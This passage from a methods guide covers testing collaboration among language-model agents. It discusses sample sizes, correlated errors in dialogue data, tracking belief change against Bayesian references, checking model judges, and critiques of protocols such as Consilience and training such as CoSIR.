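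accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*)² ÷ 3.

A score of 58% corresponds to *q* = 0.5, so half of the needed facts never arrive even though the group is right more often than not. The 70% score with scripted partners corresponds to *q* = 2/3. Those partners answer every question correctly, so the booking agent must be failing to ask for a third of the facts. Ordinary teammates can also volunteer facts, so the difference between 58% and 70% does not exactly measure the teammates' share of the failures.

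The random baseline has to choose from the same options as the agents. If a program offers a shortlist of good moves, as it does for CRAFT's builder, random choices should come from that shortlist.

### Check prompts, known answers and reasoning settings

**Prompts** can change a result completely. Chen and colleagues ran every task with an ordinary prompt and with one that added advice from collaboration theory, such as keeping track of what teammates know. In the hidden-profile task with limited messages, the added advice cut the share of correct votes from 100% to 0% for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6, but raised it from 0% to 33% for Llama-4. All of GPT-5.5's agents changed their votes during the discussion with the ordinary prompt, but none did with the added advice.

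Every accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for this task is a multiple of one third, as it would be if it came from a single group of three. Each figure may therefore rest on one discussion, and some of the difference between prompts could be chance. Testers should write several prompts in advance, run every model more than once with each prompt, and report the range as well as the average. Anyone who wants to use the best prompt for each model should choose it using separate tasks.

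Published answers can enter a model's training data. The no-communication control helps to detect this. If the booking agent found the right room 60% of the time by itself, it would have to be using more than its own facts, such as a remembered answer or a clue in the wording. But the control could miss a model that recognises a task only after the discussion has revealed more of it. It is safer to generate new tasks with different solutions, keep some unpublished, and compare scores on the published and unpublished tasks.

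Hsu and Lu's tasks come from a public benchmark, so their models may have seen the solutions. That would probably help most with direct access, where an agent can repeat a remembered series of actions on its own. It could make the drop from direct access to six desks look larger than it is.

**Reasoning settings** with the same name may use different amounts of computation, especially across companies. A tester can give each model the same budget of tokens or money to help choose a system at a fixed price, or run each at its strongest setting to see what it can do. Running each model at two settings shows whether the ranking depends on this choice. The partners' settings matter too. Hsu and Lu ran the tested agents with high reasoning effort and the desks with none, which may have made the desks more likely to mishandle a request.

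A company can also change a model during an experiment, and gpt-5.6-sol had no fixed, dated version that Hsu and Lu could use. So they ran each task under every arrangement in succession, rotating the order of the arrangements, to make a change in the service less likely to affect only one arrangement.

### Set the sample size

The number of tasks depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. When two models attempt the same tasks, an approximate formula is

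number of tasks = 7.8 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²,

where *d* is the average difference between the models and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference from task to task. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With direct access, the largest gap between Hsu and Lu's models was 0.093 and *s* was 0.334, so the formula gives about 100 tasks. With a small-sample correction, they calculate 104 for direct access, 249 for one desk and only 6 for six desks.

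The 6 tasks are enough only for the largest gap, between gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.6-sol. The two newest models differ by less than two points with six desks, and the same formula gives more than 2,000 tasks to compare them. A tester should therefore base *d* on the models under consideration.

More tasks usually help more than repeated runs of the same ones. If *a* is the standard deviation between tasks and *b* the standard deviation between runs of one task, then with *K* tasks and *R* runs of each,

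standard error = √(*a*² ÷ *K* + *b*² ÷ (*K* × *R*)).

With invented values of *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, three runs of 18 tasks give a standard error of 8.9 points. Thirty runs of the same 18 tasks reduce it to 7.3 points. A single run of 54 tasks reduces it to 6.8 points and takes a tenth as many games as the thirty runs.

The budget should include a pilot. Haduong and colleagues used four of their 12 teams to adjust the difficulty and excluded another because a member left early, so their final data covers seven. Hsu and Lu found after their first batch that eight of the 18 tasks did not match the originals. They corrected what the simulated customer knew or asked for and reran 384 of their 864 games. Reading a few complete transcripts of each task before the full run can catch such errors with less work.

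### Count independent dialogues

Answers from the same discussion influence one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. The card puzzle provides a published example. For groups with the FAAF intervener whose members were supposed to disregard its advice, Nath and colleagues report a strict score of 52.6% with a standard error of 1.3 points. For a share *p* of *n* independent answers, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), so

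*n* = 0.526 × 0.474 ÷ 0.013² ≈ 1,475.

But there were only 50 dialogues. Nath and colleagues define the strict score as one result per group, which would give 50 observations. Counting each participant's final answer would give at most 300, since groups in this dataset have two to six members. Even if all 300 were independent, the standard error would be 2.9 points.

A formula in the paper's appendix probably explains the difference. It divides the variation between dialogues by the square root of the number of turns, which treats turns as independent. The appendix also lists the number of dialogues as an alternative divisor. Each dialogue has ten turns, so if the reported error is based on turns, basing it on dialogues would make it √10 times larger, or 4.1 points.

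If all the answers within a dialogue were the same, there would be only 50 independent observations and the standard error would be √(0.526 × 0.474 ÷ 50), or 7.1 points. For cases in between, a tester can multiply the simple standard error by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of answers per dialogue and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 1,475 answers from 50 dialogues, *m* is 29.5, and a correlation of just 0.1 doubles the error from 1.3 to 2.6 points. Members of a group that is trying to agree will usually have much more similar answers than that.

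The choice of standard error affects the conclusion. In the same condition, FAAF scores 52.6% and DPO scores 42.8%, a gap of 9.8 points. With the published standard errors, the gap is more than five times its standard error. If each score instead has a standard error of about 7 points, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Pairing can recover some precision. If both interveners started from the same 50 opening dialogues, a tester can compare their results opening by opening, so that easy and hard openings affect both equally. If the paired results correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from about 10 points to 7, but the 9.8-point gap would still be only 1.4 times its standard error.

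Resampling whole dialogues handles both problems without a formula for the correlation:

1. For each opening, calculate the final group score with each intervener and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw 50 openings at random from the original 50, allowing repeats. Keep all the answers and both interveners' results for each opening together.
3. Average the 50 differences.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages gives an approximate 95% interval.

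For example, suppose five openings give differences of 1, 0, 0, 1 and −1, which average 0.2. One draw might include the first opening twice, the second once and the last twice, which averages 0. Real tests need many more than five openings, because intervals from so few are unreliable.

If the interveners started from different openings, the tester should resample each set of openings separately. In a benchmark with many tasks, the tester should resample whole tasks instead of openings and keep tasks that differ only in names or numbers together. The 50 card dialogues all concern essentially the same puzzle, so even a correct interval would not show how well FAAF works on other problems.

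## Measuring belief change turn by turn

A group's final accuracy doesn't show how its members reached their answers. An agent may end with the right answer because it was right from the start, because a teammate's fact changed its mind, or because it gave in to a majority that happened to be right. An agent that gave in would have followed a wrong majority just as readily. An agent can also revise its beliefs correctly and still be wrong, for example if it believes two reliable instruments that both misread a pump. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record what each agent believed after each turn and what it had read by then.

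### Four ways to read a belief

The most direct way to measure belief change is to ask each agent privately for its answer between turns, as Mansuri and colleagues did to find disagreement that agents kept out of the discussion. Recording only the agent's chosen answer misses changes in confidence, such as a drop from 90% to 55% sure of the same option. The answer can also change when the belief hasn't, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. An agent that favours one of two answers 60% of the time will answer the same question differently on two occasions 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Researchers can estimate how much of the apparent change is noise by asking twice with no message in between.

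Probabilities capture changes in confidence. An agent can write down a number, or the tester can read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer before it picks one. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method with multiple-choice questions. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers repeat each question until every option has been in every position, and then average the results. If a model is 60% sure of heads but adds 10 points to whichever option comes first, it gives heads 70% in one order and 50% in the other, which average to 60%. The bias cancels exactly only if a position adds the same amount to whichever option is in it, which is impossible for probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

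Even without this bias, the probability a model gives an answer may differ from what it believes. Someone who thinks a coin lands heads 70% of the time should predict heads on every flip. A model that does this gives "heads" a probability near 100%, even though it doesn't believe the coin nearly always lands heads. Asking the model to state the chance of heads as a number avoids this problem, although the stated number may not fit the model's choices.

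Researchers can rarely interrupt people after every remark to ask what they believe, so they infer beliefs from the dialogue. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (Obiso, Lai and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic rule "saying is believing". The rule fails when someone agrees out of politeness or on instruction, and it cannot be applied to a member who stays silent. Most remarks also reveal little. In the Weights Task recordings, only 271 of the 1,822 utterances that Khebour and colleagues examined stated, accepted or doubted something relevant to the group's common ground.

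Actions are the fourth source. An agent that books a room presumably believes the room is suitable. But different beliefs can lead to the same booking, and an agent may just be following an instruction. It may also know something and fail to act on it, which is the belief-action gap from the kitchen experiments.

Asking an agent what it believes may also change the belief. A question about the disk can remind the agent to check the disk, and an agent that has written "the update" may keep defending that answer. With language models, a tester can question a copy of the agent and then discard the copy, so the original never sees the question. This protects the rest of the discussion, but the copy may still form an opinion only because it was asked for one. If copying is impractical, the tester can ask the questions in half of the dialogues and compare the final answers with those from the other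 half.

### The same number of changes, for better and worse

Suppose two groups each give 100 answers to yes-or-no questions before and after discussion. In group A, 30 answers go from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. In group B, 20 go each way. Both groups changed 40% of their answers, so a change-of-mind rate cannot distinguish them. The net gain can:

net gain = changes from wrong to right − changes from right to wrong.

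It is 20 for group A and 0 for group B.

Now suppose that in each group, new evidence reached the agent between the two answers in 50 cases. In the other 50, the agent only learned that others disagreed:

| Changes | With new evidence | Without new evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, wrong to right | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Group A, right to wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Group A, net gain | +12 | +8 | +20 |
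| Group B, wrong to right | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Group B, right to wrong | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Group B, net gain | +12 | −12 | 0 |

The groups respond to evidence equally well and give in to teammates equally often, changing 22 of 50 answers without any new evidence. Group A does better only because its agents mostly give in to ones who are right. On questions where the majority starts out wrong, group A could easily do as badly as group B.

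The result depends on what counts as new evidence. A fact counts only if the agent has not read it before. In the card puzzle, the agent receives no new facts, but a sound argument about the 7 still justifies a change, so a tester needs a separate category for new arguments. Many messages combine a fact with a vote. To find out which one changed the agent's belief, the tester can show one copy of the agent the message without the fact and another copy the message without the vote.

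Some of the changes without evidence may be noise. If 10% of answers change when the tester asks twice with no message in between, noise alone would produce about five of the 22. How much a group can gain also depends on how many of its answers are wrong at first. If 60 of group A's answers started out wrong, discussion corrected half of them and spoiled a quarter of the 40 right ones. A group that starts with ten wrong answers can gain at most ten. Misleading evidence can justify changing a right answer to a wrong one, and a tester who wants to credit such changes needs to know what the evidence supported at each turn.

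### Comparing a path with a Bayesian reference

BayesBench supplies this for a few simple tasks. In one, a model watches 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2),

which is 67% after three heads in four flips. The seven models that Samanta and colleagues tested have 3 to 70 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024. They usually moved in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

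The researchers interpreted the larger models' extreme answers as overconfidence. However, they had prompted the models to "Predict the next flip" and answer with a single letter. A model that always chose the more likely side would produce the same extremes, even if it had estimated the coin's bias perfectly. Repeating the task with a question about the percentage of heads would show which explanation is correct.

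In a second task, the model receives 50 film ratings from one user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measure how far the model's probabilities are from the Bayesian ones using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives the four types 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% and the Bayesian probabilities are 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the distance is (20 + 0 + 10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20. A distance of 0 means the two sets of probabilities match, and 100 means they do not overlap.

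| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The large models were better at identifying the user but further from the reference when they predicted the rating, so judging their beliefs about the user from their predictions would underestimate how accurate those beliefs were. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably use what they have inferred. Part of the gap may arise because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the reference also used the spread. A model that identifies the user correctly but assigns all its probability to four stars will be far from a reference that divides its probability among three, four and five.

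The benchmark also shows that a conversation can change how a model uses evidence. In a medical task, models judged how urgent a patient's symptoms were, either from a plain series of details or by talking to a simulated patient who reported them accurately. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a final probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower after the conversation than after the plain series. The two largest showed no clear difference. The simulated patient rephrased the details, so some information may have been lost.

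### Separating evidence from drift

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when someone has changed their mind for a reason. It contains 2,400 invented histories of a user talking to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions, on health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, the user meets new evidence and changes a belief. In others, the conversation leans towards a different view but offers no evidence, and the user's belief should stay as it was. After each session, the model estimates the user's beliefs on a scale from −1 to 1.

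The most useful of the four scores is the evidence sensitivity index:

index = share of evidence sessions with a change − share of no-evidence sessions with a change.

An estimate has to move by more than 0.15 to count as a change. A model scores 0 if it changes its estimate in every session or never changes it. When the models could look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama-3 8B 0.19. All three models are old.

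A tester can apply the same subtraction to agents' own answers in a discussion. In the example with 100 answers, each group changed 18 of 50 answers with new evidence and 22 of 50 without, so each scores 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08. The negative score means that the agents changed their answers more often in response to disagreement than to evidence. The score doesn't measure whether the changes were improvements, so testers should report it with the net gain.

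Myakala and colleagues interpret BeliefShift's scores too broadly. The scores measure how well a model follows the user's beliefs and leave out the model's own. The researchers also take them as evidence that current models pull users towards other views, but the users' lines were fixed in advance, so no model could have influenced them. The published formula for one of the scores, drift coherence, also has a fault. It compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's true change, which should be zero in sessions without evidence. If that change is exactly zero, every model gets a perfect score.

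Both benchmarks feed evidence to a single model with no teammates. In a group, what an agent learns depends on what it asks and what others choose to mention, and its own messages become evidence for everyone else. A tester can account for this by comparing the agent's belief with two reference probabilities, one based on the evidence the agent has read and one based on all the evidence in the group. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a probability of 40%, while the evidence it has read supports 60% and the pooled evidence supports 90%. The agent falls 20 points short because it updated badly and another 30 because information never reached it. BayesBench can detect only the first shortfall.

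### Tracking common ground automatically

A group's common ground also changes from turn to turn, and researchers have tried to track it with software. Many of these programs use dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what people know, including what they know about each other's knowledge.

Suppose Ana and Ben know that a green block weighs 10, 20 or 30 grams. The logic represents this as three possible worlds. Someone then makes a public announcement to both of them that the block weighs more than 10 grams, which removes the 10-gram world. Because they heard it together, each also knows that the other has ruled out 10 grams, which would not follow if each had read the sentence alone. In the logic's notation, [!*p*]*q* means that *q* holds after an announcement of *p*.

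The basic logic assumes that announcements are true and that everyone accepts them. Khebour and colleagues relaxed these assumptions for the Weights Task in 2024. In their version, a statement only adds evidence at first, and it rules out possible weights once somebody accepts it. A small neural network classifies each remark as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt, using words, tone of voice, gestures and actions. Another component identifies the claim, and logical rules then update the lists of open questions, evidence and facts. The rules also add simple conclusions, such as the blue block's weight once the group accepts that it equals the red block's.

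The researchers compared these lists with lists based on human annotations, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × items in both lists ÷ (items in the first + items in the second).

If a program lists four facts when the group has accepted six, and three are in both lists, it scores twice the shared facts divided by the total length of the two lists, or 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Across the ten groups, the list of facts averaged 0.43, and the facts and evidence combined averaged 0.89. The program therefore usually had the right claims but often misjudged whether the group had accepted them. Even the 0.89 overstates its performance, because in these runs it looked up each remark's claim in the human annotations.

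Zhu and colleagues tried a similar logic pipeline on their block-puzzle recordings in 2026 and compared it with language models. Their annotators had labeled speech, gestures and actions, and had also recorded which claims each person accepted, doubted or denied. The pipeline assumes that people believe what they see, do and say. Once two participants accept that a certain green block is on a certain red one, this becomes common ground between them. A doubt removes the doubter from the pair sharing that belief, and a denial deletes the shared belief. These rules matter for studying revision because the basic logic can only remove possibilities, so it cannot restore one that a group has wrongly ruled out.

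The researchers turned each method's output into a prediction of the structure on the table and scored it with the Dice measure. These are the averages for the nine groups that finished the puzzle:

| Method | Input | Average over turns | Final structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Actions only | 0.219 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions only | 0.276 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 | Actions only | 0.382 | 0.159 |
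| Llama-3.2-3B | Speech, gestures and actions | 0.118 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-4B | Speech, gestures and actions | 0.139 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 | Speech, gestures and actions | 0.029 | 0.250 |
| Logic pipeline | Speech, gestures and actions | 0.062 | 0.369 |

With the full input, the logic pipeline beat only the GPT-5 models, and that difference was not statistically significant. Two small language models predicted the final structure better than the pipeline did. The GPT-5 models were the best with actions alone, but with the full input they got nothing right for two of the groups. Such a complete failure may be due to the format of their answers, so a tester should read the raw output before concluding that they cannot follow the conversation. The two kinds of input also required different output formats, so it is unclear whether speech and gestures caused the better final scores.

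The structure is a convenient reference, but it records what the builder did and does not show when a director silently disagrees. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked the language models for the common ground, the final lists overlapped with the pipeline's by only 0.14 to 0.36. The methods disagree, but this result does not show which is closer to what the people believed.

In the group that failed the puzzle, Qwen and the GPT-5 models matched the pipeline perfectly. Zhu and colleagues explain that the group's members shared few beliefs, so all the methods produced short or empty lists. A program that always returned an empty list would also do well on such a group, so a tester should include both groups with plenty of common ground and groups with little.

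### Computing friction from beliefs

Nath and colleagues' interveners worked from written descriptions of frictive states. Other researchers calculate friction from the beliefs themselves. Obiso and colleagues represent a participant's beliefs about the five blocks as five numbers. Someone who believes that red and blue each weigh 10 grams has the list [10, 10, 0, 0, 0]. The claim that blue does not weigh 10 grams becomes [0, −10, 0, 0, 0]. Friction grows with

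1 − cosine similarity,

where cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Here the similarity is −100 ÷ (14.1 × 10) = −0.71, so the friction is 1.71. With the simplest settings, hearing the claim lowers the participant's entry for blue from 10 to 2.9. The lower number represents a weaker belief that blue weighs 10 grams, not a belief that it weighs 2.9.

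This definition treats new information as friction even if it contradicts nothing. A first claim about the green block has a similarity of 0 to the list above, so its friction is 1. A tester who wants to find conflicts should count only negative similarities.

Obiso and colleagues tested the method on four groups from the Weights Task. They followed the beliefs of each group's quietest member and used a statistical model, fitted to the other three groups, to turn that person's final list into weights. The error was 2 to 3 grams for three groups and 7.7 grams for the fourth. But all the groups ended with the same correct weights. A program that ignored the conversation and copied the answer from the other groups would have had no error, so the result is not evidence that the method tracks beliefs. Predicting what individual members believe halfway through, when they still differ, would test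 this.

Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published in August, look for misunderstandings that nobody has noticed. They use the HCRC Map Task, a set of recordings in which one person guides another along a route and their maps differ. Suppose the guide's map has two mills and the follower's has one. The guide says "the mill" and means the northern one, while the follower takes it to be the southern one. For each such phrase, the researchers record four things:

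- what the speaker means
- what the listener understands
- what the speaker thinks the listener understood
- what the listener thinks the speaker meant

The first two entries differ in this case, but each person assumes the other means the same mill. The conversation sounds smooth until the follower gets lost.

A fixed formula combines the four entries and some features of the dialogue into a friction score. The weights are 0.15 for the listener's uncertainty, 0.20 for open contradiction, 0.30 for the risk that the difference between the maps will cause further errors, and 0.35 for conflict between the beliefs. In the test recordings, phrases that people misunderstood averaged 0.39 and the rest averaged 0.19. The method detected 45 of the 69 misunderstandings (65%). Without the cases that the researchers attribute to the last two entries, it detected 26%.

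They conclude that beliefs about the other person's beliefs are essential for finding misunderstandings. By their definitions, however, the first two entries differ in every such case, so comparing those two should be enough to flag a misunderstanding. The last two entries are more useful for deciding what to do next, since a pair that has noticed the problem may need no help. The program can also use later parts of the conversation to work out what people believed earlier. A live assistant could not do this, so it would probably catch fewer misunderstandings.

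### Checking a model judge against people

Testers often use one language model to judge another's beliefs because human judges are slow and expensive. *Mind the Gap* used GPT-5 for the last two entries. A model judge can mistake a polite phrase for acceptance. Even the classifier built for the Weights Task labeled "yeah they're together" an acceptance when it was a new statement, and "so okay" a statement when it was an acceptance. A judge that reads the whole transcript may also credit an agent with knowing a fact that only its teammates have seen. The tester can prevent this by showing the judge only what that agent had read by that turn.

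Random errors also make beliefs appear to change when they haven't. If a judge is right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no belief that stays the same, and its errors are independent, its labels for two turns will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A reported change-of-mind rate of 18% could therefore be due entirely to the judge's mistakes.

To check GPT-5's labels, the researchers behind *Mind the Gap* had 60 examples annotated by hand without showing GPT-5's answers. The labels agreed in 82% of cases for the speaker's beliefs about the listener and 80% for the listener's beliefs about the speaker. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

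*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa values were 0.80 and 0.77, close to the raw agreement, because two random guesses among many landmarks rarely match. With yes-or-no labels, the correction for chance can be large. If the judge and the human each answer "accepted" 80% of the time, they will agree by chance in 68% of cases, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

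Sixty examples leave an uncertainty of about 10 points either way and may include few of the cases that matter. People misunderstood only 9% of the phrases in the test recordings, so a random sample of 60 would include five or six misunderstandings. A tester should therefore add examples of rare events, such as changes of mind and silent disagreements, and report the judge's accuracy on them separately. Comparing the judge's errors across the models under test also helps, since a judge that makes more errors on one model's style than on another's will distort the ranking.

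At least two people should label the examples without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the category is too vague, and no judge can do well on it. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.50 for statements, acceptances and doubts in the Weights Task, but 0.81 for the belief labels in the block puzzle.

Once the tester knows the judge's error rates, a simple correction gives a better estimate of how common an event is:

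true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a judge flags capitulation in 20% of turns. In the human-labelled sample, it detected 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the other turns. The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%.

Human labels can confirm only that the judge labels transcripts as a careful person would. Both the judge and the annotators may mistake pretended agreement for real agreement, so when the agents are language models, the tester should also compare the judge's labels with the agents' private answers from the same turns.

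## Whether protocols and training improve collaboration in general

A developer whose agents collaborate badly can change the procedure they follow or train the underlying models. Either change can raise a benchmark score without making the agents better at collaborating elsewhere. For example, each HiddenBench agent holds one private fact, so the agents could solve most of the tasks if a rule made each of them post one fact the others may lack. The same rule would be little help to two coding agents that have each read thousands of lines and must work out which ones matter to the other.

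Nath and colleagues trained and tested FAAF on the same two tasks, so their results cannot settle whether protocols and training improve collaboration in general. Four other approaches from 2026 provide more evidence, but only one was tested on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

### Steering the discussion

Consilience, the program that Babu and colleagues built to steer HiddenBench discussions, asks each agent after every message how probable it finds each answer. It then chooses one of four interventions:

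- **Challenge** asks the agent that disagrees most with the group to test the leading answer.
- **Clarify** asks that agent to explain its view.
- **Seek evidence** asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.
- **Route** asks that agent for concise evidence for or against an option.

A controller (fixed rules, a small neural network or a language model) proposes the intervention. To check the proposal, the program tries all four interventions on copies of the discussion and computes a loss for each. The loss rises with uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and early confidence without new evidence, and falls when a message adds evidence. The proposal's regret is its loss minus the lowest of the four losses. For example, if "route" has a loss of 0.25 and the best intervention has a loss of 0.20, the regret is 0.05.

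Conformal calibration sets the largest regret the program will accept. Suppose 19 earlier discussions each supply one regret for the same round. If the new discussion comes from the same process, its regret is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the earlier 19. The program uses that value as its threshold and replaces any proposal whose regret exceeds it with the best intervention it tried.

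The guarantee covers regret in a single round, not whether the final answer is right. A message that makes a group confident in a wrong answer can still lower the loss. The program also doesn't need the threshold to choose well, because it has already tried every intervention and could always take the best one. Averaged over the 12 models tested, the conformal step changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points with any controller. This comparison is rough, because the results with the step are all multiples of 1/45 and so probably come from fewer than the full 65 tasks.

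The conformal step also does not decide when a group has communicated enough. Only the fixed rules and one version of the language-model controller can end a discussion by calling a vote. In 400 trials with Qwen3-8B, the program picked at random among acceptable interventions. Groups under these two controllers stopped after 3 to 5 rounds on average and succeeded 63% to 65% of the time. Groups under the two controllers that could not call a vote talked for nearly 10 rounds and succeeded 83% of the time.

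Consilience nevertheless scores far above ordinary discussion. Babu and colleagues also tested it on travel-planning tasks they had generated, in which three or four travellers with private preferences choose among four plans. These are averages over 12 models on each benchmark, though not the same 12:

| Procedure | HiddenBench | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 9% | 25% |
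| Ordinary discussion | 27% | 50% |
| All the facts, no discussion | 70% | 37% |
| Consilience with fixed rules | 83% | 65% |
| Consilience with a small neural network | 77% | 51% |
| Consilience with a language model that can call a vote | 80% | 67% |

The prompts may explain much of the HiddenBench gain. In Consilience, each agent's prompt identifies the facts only that agent can see and includes a request to share relevant evidence. All four interventions repeat the request for evidence. The ordinary discussions appear to follow HiddenBench's original procedure, which neither identifies those facts nor includes the request. Running ordinary discussions with Consilience's prompts would show how much the steering adds. The choice of intervention seems to matter less than the prompts, since removing any one of the four lowered average accuracy by less than five points.

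The travel tasks are a harder test of whether the gain carries over. On these tasks, the best controller added 17 points to ordinary discussion instead of 56. Agents with all the facts did worse than ordinary groups, perhaps because the right plan depends on adding up many preferences and discussion gives agents more chances to do that. Part of Consilience's gain may also come from these extra chances.

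### Exchanging probabilities

Agents that cannot share everything they know could tell each other only which action they prefer, or also how sure they are. The case for exchanging probabilities starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that if two people begin with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, their probabilities for an event must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that such people can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their current probabilities.

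Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) give a two-agent example in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. A restart fixes a server unless its network check and disk check have both failed. Both checks fail together 10% of the time, and each of the other three combinations of results occurs 30% of the time. Alice sees only the network check, and Bob sees only the disk check.

If Alice's check failed, a restart will work with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. If it passed, the probability is 100%. She recommends a restart either way, and so does Bob. If they share only their recommendations, they always agree and are wrong 10% of the time.

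Now suppose both checks have failed and they exchange probabilities. Alice says 75%, so Bob infers that her check has failed. He knows that his has too, so his probability drops from 75% to 0. When he reports this, hers drops to 0 as well. They started with the same probability, but each still learned something from hearing the other's.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. If Alice and Bob each see the result of one check, a restart works only when the two results match, and all four combinations are equally likely, each will estimate a 50% chance of success whatever they see. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although their two results together determine whether the restart will work.

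Language models do not update their beliefs perfectly, so Shi and colleagues rely on a weaker condition, calibration. An agent is calibrated if the actions it gives a 70% chance of being right are right 70% of the time. In a conversation, this should also hold when we count only the cases where its partner has just sent a given message. If it doesn't, the agent has failed to use some of the information in that message.

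The test used six-by-six mazes like those of Davidson and colleagues, but with a single correct route. Two agents exchanged four short messages before each move, and one wrong move ended the game. Stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move with GPT-5 and two small GPT-5.4 models, and helped only slightly with GPT-4.1-mini.

The researchers then trained a small network on 100 solved mazes to correct the stated probabilities, also using the partner's previous message. All four models solved at least twice as many mazes with the corrected probabilities as with the raw ones.

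Part of this gain comes from the layout of the mazes. Every route runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude alternative that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. It did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. Testing on mazes with random starts and goals would show how much of the gain remains without this shortcut.

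Agents exchanging corrected probabilities also did better than agents writing free text, who solved almost no mazes. But Shi and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano in that comparison, and they prompted the agents to hurry. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, pairs of GPT-5 agents writing free text finished 97% of their mazes. Exchanging probabilities is therefore most promising when messages must be short or the agents cannot make good use of long ones.

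### Rewarding useful messages

A model can also learn to collaborate through training. Rewarding only the final answer gives it little guidance, because a useful message in a failed discussion gets no reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSIR, which calculates a value for each message.

The training task is a table of four options and five attributes, with every entry rated −1, 0 or +1. Two to four agents each see part of the table and have to find the option with the highest total. A program works out how probable the correct option is given the ratings each agent has read, then adds up the team's surprisal:

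team surprisal = −Σ log₂ *P*(correct option | what agent *i* has read).

Suppose that, based on what they know, two listeners each give the correct option a probability of 1/4, and a teammate shares a rating that raises it to 1/2. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total before some adjustments. Repeating a rating everyone knows earns nothing and incurs a small penalty. A lucky guess also earns nothing, because the speaker must have seen the rating or heard it from a teammate.

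The program scores each request by the value a truthful reply would have, even if no reply comes. To reward agents for using information, it also asks them privately for their choice and each option's total. It scores the choice by how well it is supported by the ratings the agent has read, so a reasonable choice can score high even if it turns out to be wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B by self-play and then tested them on seven other tasks. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for the final outcome only. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

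| Test | What agents do | Untrained | Outcome reward | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Pool facts and choose an option | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| SILO-BENCH | Calculate from divided data | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA | Combine facts from separate documents | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat | Solve mathematical problems interactively | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm | Answer under peer influence | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
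| Einstein Puzzles | Reason from divided clues | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Collaboration Tax | Coordinate divided information or duties | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |

All three models improved on all seven tasks, by an average of 3.5 to 4.6 points per task, compared with 0.2 to 1.6 points with the outcome reward. This is good evidence of a small gain beyond the rating table. But both Qwen models improved most on HiddenBench, the test most like the training, in which 45% of the games were hidden profiles with numbers in place of stories.

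The discussions also changed. Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts on HiddenBench, up from 68.5%. Across the three models and three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. But the share in which agents did not know when to stop rose from 18.5% to 22.4%, and repetition was as frequent as before.

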